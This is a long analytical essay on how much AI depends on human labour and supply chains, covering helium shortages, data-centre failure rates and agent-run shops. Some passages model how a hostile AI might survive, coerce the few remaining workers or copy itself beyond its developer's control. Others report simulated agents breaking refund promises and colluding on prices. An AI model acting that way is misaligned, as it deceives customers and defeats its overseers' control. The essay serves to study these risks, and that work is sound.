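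A gas-fired power station also needs a constant supply of fuel. The pipeline that delivers it and the railway that carries replacement turbine blades may cross regions that otherwise have nothing to do with AI. Almost every input depends on roads and ports, so a map that lists only factories will be incomplete. For example, a wafer maker can't get quartz from a working mine if there is no way to ship it.

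### How the loss of Qatar's helium spread

In 2026 the war with Iran interrupted the supply of helium, which many lists of what AI needs leave out. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar produced about 30% of the world's supply at one complex, Ras Laffan. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that the state gas company halted production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks. Two days later it declared force majeure, meaning that events outside its control prevented it from meeting its contracts. Strikes on 18 and 19 March did damage that will take years to repair and will cut Qatar's yearly helium exports by 14% even after production restarts.

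The same strikes cut Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas (LNG) by 17%. In BNN Bloomberg's *Iran attack wipes out 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity* (2026), QatarEnergy's chief executive estimated that the damage would cost $20 billion a year in lost revenue and take three to five years to repair.

Chipmakers blow helium across the back of a wafer during etching because the gas carries heat away quickly and evenly. At Polar Semiconductor, a manufacturer in Minnesota, 40% to 50% of the machines use helium. Polar's president says in CBS News's *Helium is way more important than you might think* that hundreds of steps involve it. Neon might do the same job, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) says it could cost 10,000 times as much.

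The shortage took weeks to reach Asia because containers that had left before the war were still arriving. These containers keep helium liquid for only 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes. Chan reports that about 200 of them, costing around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. Producers elsewhere could therefore have helium to sell but no containers to ship it in.

Distributors soon began rationing helium. In March, the US supplier Airgas told a customer to expect no more than half its usual monthly supply, with a surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. By the end of the month, the Swiss company VAT, which makes components for the semiconductor industry, said the shortage was affecting its production, according to Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). The shortage therefore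 threatened chip factories' supply of equipment as well as gas.

Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought almost 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). On 10 July China restricted its own helium exports, which could tighten the market further, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's temporary helium export ban*. By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

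The disruption continued into the autumn. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reported in October that force majeure would run into early December. Short-term helium prices had tripled by then. One of Polar's three suppliers was rationing helium, and a University of Chicago laboratory that works on cancer drugs had to choose which of its machines to keep cold. But in November a chemist told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting its plants.

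Chip factories had several advantages in securing helium. The world produced about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, and the semiconductor industry uses about a fifth of that, or about 38 million. A 30% loss still leaves about 133 million, three and a half times what chipmakers need. Suppliers tend to put chipmaking and medicine first in a shortage, and helium is such a small part of a chip's cost that manufacturers can outbid most other users.

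They also had stocks to draw on. One Korean professor estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix had several months' supply, though neither company would discuss its stock. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar, so four months' supply would have covered the loss of Qatari helium for about six months, until early September. American helium was arriving in quantity well before then.

Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, predicted on 31 March that the loss of helium would probably make little difference to chip sales, because the industry's supply managers react quickly. He seems to have been right so far, as TSMC's sales were 12.1% higher in the three months after he wrote than in the three months before. That doesn't show what a longer or larger loss would do, and the United States no longer has its federal helium reserve, which it sold in 2024.

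The war threatened several inputs at once, so a separate record for each would have missed part of the danger. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that South Korea bought 90% of its imported bromine, which chipmakers also need, from Israel. The Korean government was watching 14 materials and types of equipment. A useful map therefore needs to show where each supplier is and which routes it uses, so that readers can see which inputs could fail together.

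The trace also needs to include the people who deal with failures. A count of the workers at Ras Laffan would leave out the gas distributors who decided whom to serve, the buyers who found new sources, and the engineers who had to check that the new supply was good enough.

### How many people it takes

Data centre staff are the smallest group. If a large Virginia site with about 50 full-time workers draws 40 MW on average, the world's data centres, at 55 GW, would be equivalent to about 1,400 such sites with 70,000 workers. About 23,000 of those workers would be at AI-focused sites. The 40 MW figure is an assumption, and smaller sites probably need more staff per megawatt, but the total is unlikely to reach the tens of millions.

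The chip and power industries employ far more people. TSMC alone has more than 80,000 employees and ASML more than 40,000, while the energy industry employs tens of millions worldwide. How many of them to count towards AI is less clear. AI-focused sites use about 0.5% of the world's electricity, so one method would assign 0.5% of electricity workers to AI. But a power station needs operators and a repair crew even if its only customer is one data centre. Assigning workers in proportion to AI's use therefore shows how much labour AI takes up today, but not how many people would have to keep working if AI were the only thing left to supply.

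All these workers need food, homes, doctors and schools, which takes still more people. If D people work directly on AI's supply chain and each needs m others to support them, the total is

N = D × (1 + m)

With 10 million direct workers and two supporters each, N is 30 million. If machines took over half the direct jobs, the supporters of those workers would no longer be needed either, so N would fall by 15 million rather than 5 million. The wider economy is hard to treat as a fixed requirement because much of it exists to support people, and an AI system needs that part only as long as it needs those people. However, the machines would have to be made and repaired, which the formula leaves out.

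In an *Asterisk* conversation with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee agrees, but neither shows a calculation. Cotra would like someone to map the whole of AI production, recording what people and machines do at each stage, and then track how the number of people changes. No detailed map of this kind seems to exist.

Their guess is at least plausible, though the support for it is weak. AI's share of electricity is about 0.5%, and the same share of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers is 18 million. But a company's electricity use is a poor guide to how many workers it has, and the calculation has the same flaw as assigning power station crews by share.

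Cotra asks whether the number could fall to a few thousand people if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee doubts it, because the remaining jobs are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. One worker can't cover the mine, a crawl space full of cables and a telephone pole on another continent, even if the three jobs together take only an hour a day.

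Counting only direct suppliers makes the total much too small. Polar buys helium from three companies, which may all depend on the same gas field. Its list of suppliers leaves out the people who work at the gas field, on the ships and in the container factory. A list of a data centre's direct suppliers would likewise include the company that sells it accelerators but not the quartz miners.

Treating every worker in the economy as indispensable is just as misleading, because chip factories would still run if every advertising agency closed tomorrow. The right test is Cotra's question of how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, but the answer depends on how long we wait. Losing all the world's teachers would have little effect on chip production next month, but in 30 years there might be nobody able to run the factories. Anyone counting the people AI needs therefore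 has to say whether the count covers a month, a few years or an indefinite period.

### What those people know

A headcount also doesn't show how hard workers are to replace. Much of their work relies on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people haven't written down. An engineer may know from experience that one machine drifts after cleaning and needs a slightly different setting, and a new engineer learns this by working alongside someone who knows it.

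The research group AI Impacts argues in an essay that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself. The group estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, after which the AI would need a new one. Each step in making GPUs has only a few main producers. Much of the expertise is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. Killing those engineers and the people who run the power grid would remove what the AI needs to keep running.

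On this view, better robots would not be enough, because making chips takes skills that most people lack even though they have capable hands. The AI might work out these skills, but it couldn't be sure of them without trying them, and an AI with long-term goals would have good reason not to risk its survival on untested skills. It could practise first, or persuade the experts to cooperate. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid more easily than they would notice deception about its aims. It also thinks that persuading every necessary expert, across many countries, would be harder than persuading a small chosen group.

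One reader commented that the essay overstates the difficulties because it doesn't try to solve them from the AI's point of view. For example, if the AI ran only a tenth of its GPUs at a time and stored the rest, a stock that normally lasts six years could in principle last 60. The stored chips and the power supply would have to survive that long, but a five-to-seven-year deadline assumes that the AI keeps everything running.

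Lee makes a similar argument about tacit knowledge that doesn't involve a hostile AI. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take decades to restart the factories, even with billions of other people to learn the work, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to handle some very specific problem. He suspects other industries have the same weakness. His estimate of decades is a judgement based on this thought experiment.

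Cotra replies that AI systems could acquire this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work is profitable. Developers could train them through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives higher scores for better results. In her original post, Cotra expects chipmakers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate once AI can do the jobs, and says AI companies could move into parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate.

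If she is right, AI Impacts' claim that people would notice the practice is also weaker. Companies would be paying AI systems to make chips, so an AI learning to do without people might appear to be doing its job.

Lee isn't sure the profits would be so large. He expects factories to have already automated most routine tasks, leaving people to deal with breakdowns. Replacing those people would save some salaries but might not make each factory much faster. Cotra answers that the main gain would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips already strains TSMC. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he wonders whether the knowledge that is hard to write down is what prevents companies from building them.

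The profit argument seems strongest for chip factories and weaker further up the supply chain, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, suggests. Chip factories can't run without helium, for example, but it adds very little to the cost of a chip, so there may be little money in automating the repair of helium containers.

Cotra also argues that sufficiently capable AI could relearn lost skills by reading textbooks and improving through trial and error. Nobody would need to have trained AI on every obscure job, but relearning would take time. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so five years would allow only about 20 complete attempts one after another. AI systems could learn faster by running many trials in parallel and testing single steps, and they could start with simpler, older chips.

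How much AI has learned before people are gone probably determines whether Lee's decades or Cotra's trial and error is closer to the truth. An AI that had spent years operating chip factories might have only a few gaps in its knowledge to fill. One that had only read about them would be more like the newcomers in Lee's thought experiment, and it would have to keep the power stations running while it learned.

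## Testing whether today's AI could keep itself running

An AI that had to relearn chipmaking would depend on its existing machines while it learned, so they would have to last until it succeeded. We can test this in two ways. In the harsher test, everyone stops work at once, and the AI has only the equipment and fuel already in place. In the milder test, people keep working but nobody subsidises the AI, so it has to earn enough to pay for everything it uses.

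Both require AI systems only to keep running, so they are easier than the self-sufficiency Cotra describes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, which also requires the systems to keep multiplying. She thinks that kind of self-sufficiency is clearly beyond today's systems.

### If everyone stopped work

If the people at a 100 MW AI site, its power stations and its fuel trucks all disappeared on an ordinary day, the servers would keep running at first, because automatic controls correct small imbalances on the grid. But nobody would deliver fuel, repair lines or decide which power stations to run. Demand would also change abruptly as offices and factories stopped. Power stations disconnect themselves when supply and demand differ too much, and people normally have to bring them back online.

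No published test seems to show how long a large grid would last without staff. A reasonable guess is a few hours to a few days in most places, and perhaps weeks where dams supply most of the power. Even well-run grids have outages every year, and without crews, the power would stay off after the first outage that needed a repair.

Once its batteries ran down, the site would depend on its diesel generators. If their tanks held enough fuel for two days at full load, software could make it last about 20 days by switching off nine-tenths of the servers. By the end of those 480 hours of running, a diesel engine is usually due for an oil change.

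A site with its own gas turbines might do better, if the pipeline kept delivering. Take the earlier example of a 1 GW site with sixteen 100 MW turbines, of which it needs ten. If each turbine runs for an average of M hours before a breakdown that needs a person, the first breakdown comes after about M/16 hours, the second after a further M/15, and so on. The seventh leaves the site short of power, after

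M × (1/16 + 1/15 + 1/14 + 1/13 + 1/12 + 1/11 + 1/10) ≈ 0.55M

If M is 2,000 hours, an illustrative figure, that takes about 46 days. The site could keep running with fewer and fewer servers until the last turbine failed, after about nine months. Six spare turbines are plenty when a crew repairs each one in turn, but they don't add much time without repairs.

Cooling would probably fail soon after the power, or before it at some sites. A 230 kW rack heats 200 litres of water by 20°C in about 73 seconds, so the chips have very little time if the pumps stop. They would normally slow down or switch themselves off before the heat damaged them. A cooling failure would therefore stop the work but leave most of the hardware intact.

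Cooling towers also need a constant water supply. A 100 MW site would use 3.6 million litres a day, so a million-litre tank would last less than seven hours once the town's pumps stopped. Dry coolers avoid this problem. Their fans, filters and pumps might run for months without attention, though a single bad leak could shut down a row of racks.

### Faults that software can clear and faults that need hands

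The servers would break down too, but software can fix many of their faults by restarting a crashed program or resetting a chip that has stopped responding. Other faults need someone to reseat a card, change a cable or fit a new part. Failure records rarely separate these two kinds of fault, partly because many records count interruptions to a training run, which don't always mean a chip has died.

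The best-known record is now history. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported in 2024 that 419 unexpected interruptions had occurred in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had cost Meta a chip, it would have lost chips at a rate of

(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9% a year

A newer record gives a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, so the 677 or so in the paper's breakdown occurred over about 74 days. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. At least 214 came from the GPUs, including 155 from their memory. Those 214 work out to about 3.3% of the GPUs a year.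 The two breakdowns may not use the same categories, so the lower rate doesn't prove that hardware has become more reliable.

Training makes hardware look more fragile than it is, because thousands of GPUs work in step and one fault can stop them all. The job then restarts from its last saved copy. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that when Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 GPUs, it had to restart more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. That is about 17,500 failures a year, or one for each GPU every 5.7 years.

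Software already handles much of this. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training despite nine interruptions a day. When a company runs a finished model for users, a fault usually affects only the machines working together on one copy, and machines running other copies can take over its requests.

Some chips also give wrong results without reporting an error. Meta's engineers look for these chips by making training repeatable on a single machine, so that the same data should always give the same result. An unattended AI could run checks like this and stop using any machine that failed. It would lose some good machines, as human operators do when they remove servers as a precaution. *From Detection to Recovery* warns that the number of servers taken out of use doesn't match the number with hardware defects.

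In clusters run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, software errors on GPUs, such as programs that hang or run out of memory, made up 7.7% of failures. GPU cards that had lost their connection to the host machine made up 2.0%, and faulty links between GPUs made up 1.7%. A restart will usually clear a hang, but someone may need to push a disconnected card back into its slot.

Network equipment seems less of a worry. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have critical errors. Over five years, these rates would affect about 3% of the links and 3% of the switches. A failed switch can cut off every server connected to it, but Alibaba connects each server to two switches, and it would be rare for both to fail.

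Other records are much less encouraging. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which proposes a way to restore a service without waiting for a repair, cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM's AI clusters. Many of those failures needed the manufacturer to fix them. It isn't clear whether the rate is per chip or per server, which matters a lot when a server holds eight chips.

Researchers also disagree about which parts are weakest. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) covers two and a half years of data from Delta, a supercomputer with three models of Nvidia GPU. GPU memory there went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. In Meta's job, however, memory caused three times as many interruptions as faulty computing circuits. Both could be right, because Cui counted errors and Meta counted interruptions, but it would be hard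 to say which spare parts an unattended site should stock.

Cui also estimated that a larger system would need 5% to 20% more GPU capacity than its work requires, to cover for machines that are out of service. This estimate assumes that technicians keep returning machines to service. Without them, the site would use up its spare machines and then lose capacity.

### A data centre with nobody inside

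Microsoft has tested what happens to servers that nobody touches. In 2018 it lowered a sealed steel tube holding 864 servers to the seabed, 117 feet deep, off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. Microsoft reports that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land (*Project Natick*).

Only eight of the 864 servers in Microsoft's underwater data centre failed in two years, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. That is about 0.5% a year, which implies about 3.7% a year on land. TechRadar gives the total as 855, which barely changes the rate.

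The engineers thought this was probably because the tube was filled with dry nitrogen, which corrodes equipment less than oxygen does, and because nobody was there to bump into things while replacing parts. If the second reason is right, the people who maintain ordinary data centres cause some of the failures there. An abandoned data centre might then lose servers more slowly than we would expect from the usual records, at least until dust, damp or heat got in.

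The experiment's servers ran without anyone on site, but they still depended on people elsewhere. The Orkney grid supplied the power and a team operated the servers remotely, while seawater carried away the heat. They were also cloud servers from 2018 rather than racks of AI accelerators, which run hotter and draw far more power in the same space. Microsoft's plan for such a site was to take failed servers offline and leave them in place, then replace everything about every five years. Software is good at taking failed servers offline, but people would have to replace the hardware.

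### How many chips would be left

If a fraction q of the accelerators fails for good each year, the share still working after t years is

(1 − q)ᵗ

The table applies this to the rates above. None of those rates is a direct count of permanently failed chips, so they only show the range.

| Yearly failure rate | Where the rate comes from | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
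| 0.5% | Underwater servers | 99.5% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| 3.3% | GPU faults in Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 97% | 90% | 85% |
| 9% | GPU faults in the Llama 3 run | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 22% | IBM, at 2% a month | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| 46% | IBM, at 5% a month | 54% | 16% | 5% |

For accelerators under heavy load, an annual failure rate of 9% seems a sensible middle assumption. It is too high in one respect, because it counts some chips that a reset would have revived. But old machines tend to fail more often than new ones, and a chip is also useless if the rest of its server breaks. If server breakdowns disabled another 5% of chips a year, 48% would still be usable after five years instead of 62%.

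The chips that still worked would also be scattered across servers. If 9% of chips failed each year, only about 2% of eight-chip servers would still have all eight working after five years. A large model usually needs several chips at once, so the software would have to regroup the working chips or switch to a smaller model.

Even so, the power would almost certainly fail first. In the turbine example, which generously assumed that gas never ran out, the last turbine stopped after about nine months. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 93% of the accelerators would still work at that point, and even at IBM's higher rate, more than 60% would. An AI in an abandoned data centre would therefore stop with most of its chips still working and its weights intact on disk. A small system with its own solar panels, batteries and dry coolers could last much longer, perhaps years, but it would run only a tiny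 fraction of today's AI.

### What an AI would have to earn

Now suppose people keep working but want paying. Over any period, an AI pays its way if

earnings ≥ computing + tools + losses + human help

Computing is the cost of running the AI. Tools include software subscriptions and, for a shop, rent and stock. Losses cover refunds, theft and bad purchases. Human help is the pay of anyone who delivers goods, checks decisions or fixes the AI's mistakes. Leaving out computing or human help can easily make an AI look self-supporting.

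Hausfather's token log in The Climate Brink provides a basis for a rough estimate of computing costs. It covers eight weeks of his agent use, and 96% of the tokens were cached. The table uses Claude Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million fresh input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with cached input at the usual tenth of the fresh price.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
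| Fresh input | 115 million | $4.00 | $461 |
| Cached input | 3,072 million | $0.40 | $1,229 |
| Output | 13 million | $20.00 | $256 |
| Total | 3,200 million | | about $1,950 |

The price of cached tokens affects the total most. If a cached token cost a hundredth as much as an output token, as in *WFDB-x*, the total would fall to about $1,330.

The 170 kWh of electricity cost about $15 at an assumed 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is under 1% of $1,950. Even 330 kWh, the top of Hausfather's range, costs only about $30. Free electricity would therefore hardly allow a company to lower its prices.

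The equipment costs much more than the electricity. A kilowatt of capacity costs about $45,000, the middle of the IEA's range, and uses 26,280 kWh if it runs at 75% for four years. That works out to about $1.70 of equipment and building per kilowatt-hour, or about $290 for Hausfather's 170 kWh. This estimate is somewhat high because the building will outlast the chips, but it is nearly twenty times the cost of the electricity.

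Electricity and equipment together make up about a sixth of the list price. The rest covers staff, research, idle machines and profit, but outsiders can't see how it is divided. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports from Anthropic's filing for its share sale that the company took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. The loss suggests that an AI expected to fund its own successors couldn't count on paying much less than list price. It doesn't show that Anthropic sells tokens for less than they cost to produce, because it covers the whole company, including the training of new models.

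An AI that used tokens as Hausfather's agents did would therefore have to earn roughly $1,000 a month to cover its computing. A person working full time at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $2,300 in eight weeks, so the agents cost nearly as much to run as that person would cost to employ. Plenty of programming work pays more than that, but this doesn't show that an agent can find the work, do it and collect the money without help.

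### Shops run by agents

Cotra mentions that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't yet run a vending machine profitably. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, had already tried this with Anthropic. In 2025 they set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude they called Claudius. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling metal cubes at a loss.

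Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. But people still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals, and Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the profits after deducting the cost of tokens or the helpers' time, so the shop may not have met the condition above.

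Adding a second agent as a manager didn't help much. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act more like friends who want to be nice than like traders.

In April 2026, Andon Labs began a harder test with a real shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company card to an agent named Luna, which also ran on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

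After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 and AI costs of about $20,000, which Andon Labs paid separately. If the revenue went back into the same account, Luna had spent about $60,000. Adding the AI brings the total to about $80,000, four times the revenue, not counting Andon Labs' staff time. Some of this was the one-off cost of opening, but the AI alone cost about as much as the shop took in.

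World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* also reports a loss of $40,000 by mid-August. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000, but that figure may be the shop's remaining balance, misread as a loss.

Luna made mistakes that a human manager would probably have avoided. It set a price of $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, which sometimes left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. But a good manager might have lost money too. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly twice the revenue, and the founders told Business Insider that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Without a similar shop run by a human, we can't tell how much of the loss was due to Luna.

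Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that by mid-May the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, since it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context.

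The café has not recovered. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in, before paying for coffee, wages and rent.

Simulations leave out real customers and physical shelves, so they test business sense more directly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark from Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 in early 2026, about 13% of that estimate. GPT-5.2 made $3,591.

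Newer models do better, though the latest result comes from a different version of the test, in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,182. The test's designers calculated the $63,000 figure, and nobody seems to have tested human shopkeepers.

Some of the simulated profit came from behaviour that would cause trouble in a real shop. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay it. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, says that in its tests, more ruthless models made more money than lenient ones like the model that runs Andon Market. A real shop that cheated customers or fixed prices with rivals would risk fines and lawsuits, which would reduce its profit.

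### Other people's banks, contracts and laws

These agents handled a lot of paperwork. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet and got permits for outdoor seating, while Luna registered the shop for rubbish collection and had a security system installed. But each agent acted through a company that people own. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Market belongs to a subsidiary of Andon Labs. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

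No major legal system treats an AI as a person who can own property, open a bank account or go to court. An agent's earnings therefore belong to a person or company that can block its payment card or close the account. If a supplier took payment and delivered nothing, only that person or company could sue.

The same arrangement also protects other people. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the businesses have no human "decision-makers", but the workers at Andon Market are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. After staff at the lab prompted Luna to look up its own attendance policy, it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The staff reviewed the decision before carrying it out. They have also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

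Claudius had similar problems in the office shop. It offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also nearly agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Every such correction is human help, even when it is unpaid.

Better models may well fix most of these mistakes, and an agent could then earn more than it costs to run, but it would depend on people just as much. The $1,950 for Hausfather's tokens buys computing only because technicians replace parts, engineers make chips and crews keep the power on. If they all stopped work, an AI would lose power no matter how much money it had.

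An AI that copied itself to another computer would still depend on people to power, cool and repair that machine. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that leading models can do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves, such as obtaining computing power and moving weights. A copy that escaped its developer's control this way could be hard to find and shut down, which is a serious safety concern.

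## Judging whether AI could maintain and multiply its own infrastructure

To do without people permanently, AI systems would have to run everything behind their computers, including the mines, chip factories and power stations.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human "suddenly dropped dead".

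"Indefinitely" makes this a demanding standard, because Cotra means that the population could grow until it reached physical limits. It would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. She expects such a population would also train much more capable AI, but leaves that out to keep the definition minimal.

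The definition covers the machinery that exists as well as what the AI can do. An AI might know how to repair a power station and still not meet it because nobody had installed the robots to do the work.

### Stages short of self-sufficiency

Full self-sufficiency would probably come late, so it helps to define some weaker stages.

| Stage | What people still do | If people disappeared |
|---|---|---|
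| AI-directed labour | Most manual work, with an AI telling them what to do | Work would soon stop |
| People at the edges | A few jobs that robots can't do | Output would fall as those jobs went undone |
| Repair without growth | Nothing | The AI population would survive at its present size |
| Self-sufficiency | Nothing | The AI population would keep growing |

In the first stage, people wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI supplies the expertise. Cotra and Lee agree that this could come well before robots can do everything, and Lee thinks it could come a decade or more before. He hopes people wouldn't agree to work this way. Cotra is more interested in how small the remaining human workforce could get. If an AI population needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, a hostile AI could try to coerce or recruit that many.

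In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) divides the problem by whether people help on site, from a distance, or not at all. He lists 21 technologies that an AI would need, such as self-repair, making spare parts and finding raw materials, and concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at the current level of technology. But he got the difficulty ratings by asking language models, so his estimate is very weak evidence about timing.

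### Making every part

In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his simplest design, a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a tape, picking up and testing parts until it finds each one it needs, then joining them together. When it has built a second machine, it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

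Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in two ways. It follows the tape to build the body of the new machine, then copies the tape without having to interpret it. The tape therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need its own description, and so on forever. Some people had argued that this regress made self-reproduction impossible.

The design has a large gap because its parts are supplied ready-made. A real population of machines would have to make its own motors and chips from raw materials.

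A NASA summer study addressed this problem in 1980 by designing a factory on the Moon. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed" with mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops, an assembly area and a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary (1981) assume that the seed takes a year to set up and can then make 100 tons of its own components a year. If every seed did the same, there would be 512 seeds after ten years.

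Whether the factory can do this depends on closure, the share of its own needs that it can meet. Freitas and Zachary divide closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must make every part, power all the work and control it without outside help. It must also make enough of each part fast enough.

Each gap in closure can create others. If a factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a bearing machine, but that machine may contain parts the factory can't make either. Suppose the factory starts with n kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average x new kinds. The full list is then

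n × (1 + x + x² + …) = n / (1 − x)

provided that x is less than 1. A factory with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 2,000 if x is 0.5, but with 100,000 if x is 0.99. If x is 1 or more, the list never ends.

Freitas and Zachary cite studies of space factories that reached 90% to 96% closure on paper. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. This is sensible for a Moon base, since the parts are light and people on Earth can make them. An AI population with nobody left to supply it would be limited to the parts it had in stock. If each new factory needed four tons of vitamin parts and 40 tons were in stock, the population could build only ten more factories.

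The last few per cent may therefore be the hardest, because the parts left over are the ones that are difficult to make. For an AI, these include the chips it runs on. An accelerator weighs very little compared with a power station, but making one takes ASML's lithography machines, purified quartz and much unwritten know-how. A factory system could have 99% closure by weight and still be unable to make a modern chip.

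Freitas and Zachary argue that the world economy already has closure, because its machines can make all its machines, though this is true only when people help. They also note that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

As early as 1980, the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would build other robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. Such a plant can have very few workers and still be far from self-sufficient if it buys its steel, chips and electricity from others.

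### Replacing machines before they wear out

Even with complete closure, the machines have to make replacements fast enough. Suppose there is one chip for every robot, along with a share of the power stations, factories and mines. Let b, c and p be the years of robot labour needed to build a robot, a chip and that share of the infrastructure, including all the mining and parts. If they last L_b, L_c and L_p years, and routine repair takes a fraction m of all robot labour, the population survives only if

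b/L_b + c/L_c + p/L_p + m ≤ 1

The left side is the share of robot labour that goes on standing still. Whatever is left can go towards growth.

To estimate b, we can start from the price of a robot. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000. At $30 an hour, that would pay for 1,000 hours of human work. A robot that matched a person's hourly output and worked around the clock would do that much work in six weeks, and one that did about a quarter as much would take half a year.

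Let b be 0.5 years, then, and let c be 0.5 as well, with chips replaced every five years. Suppose the infrastructure takes 3 years of labour per robot and lasts 20 years, and repair takes 20% of all labour. If a robot lasts two years, the share is

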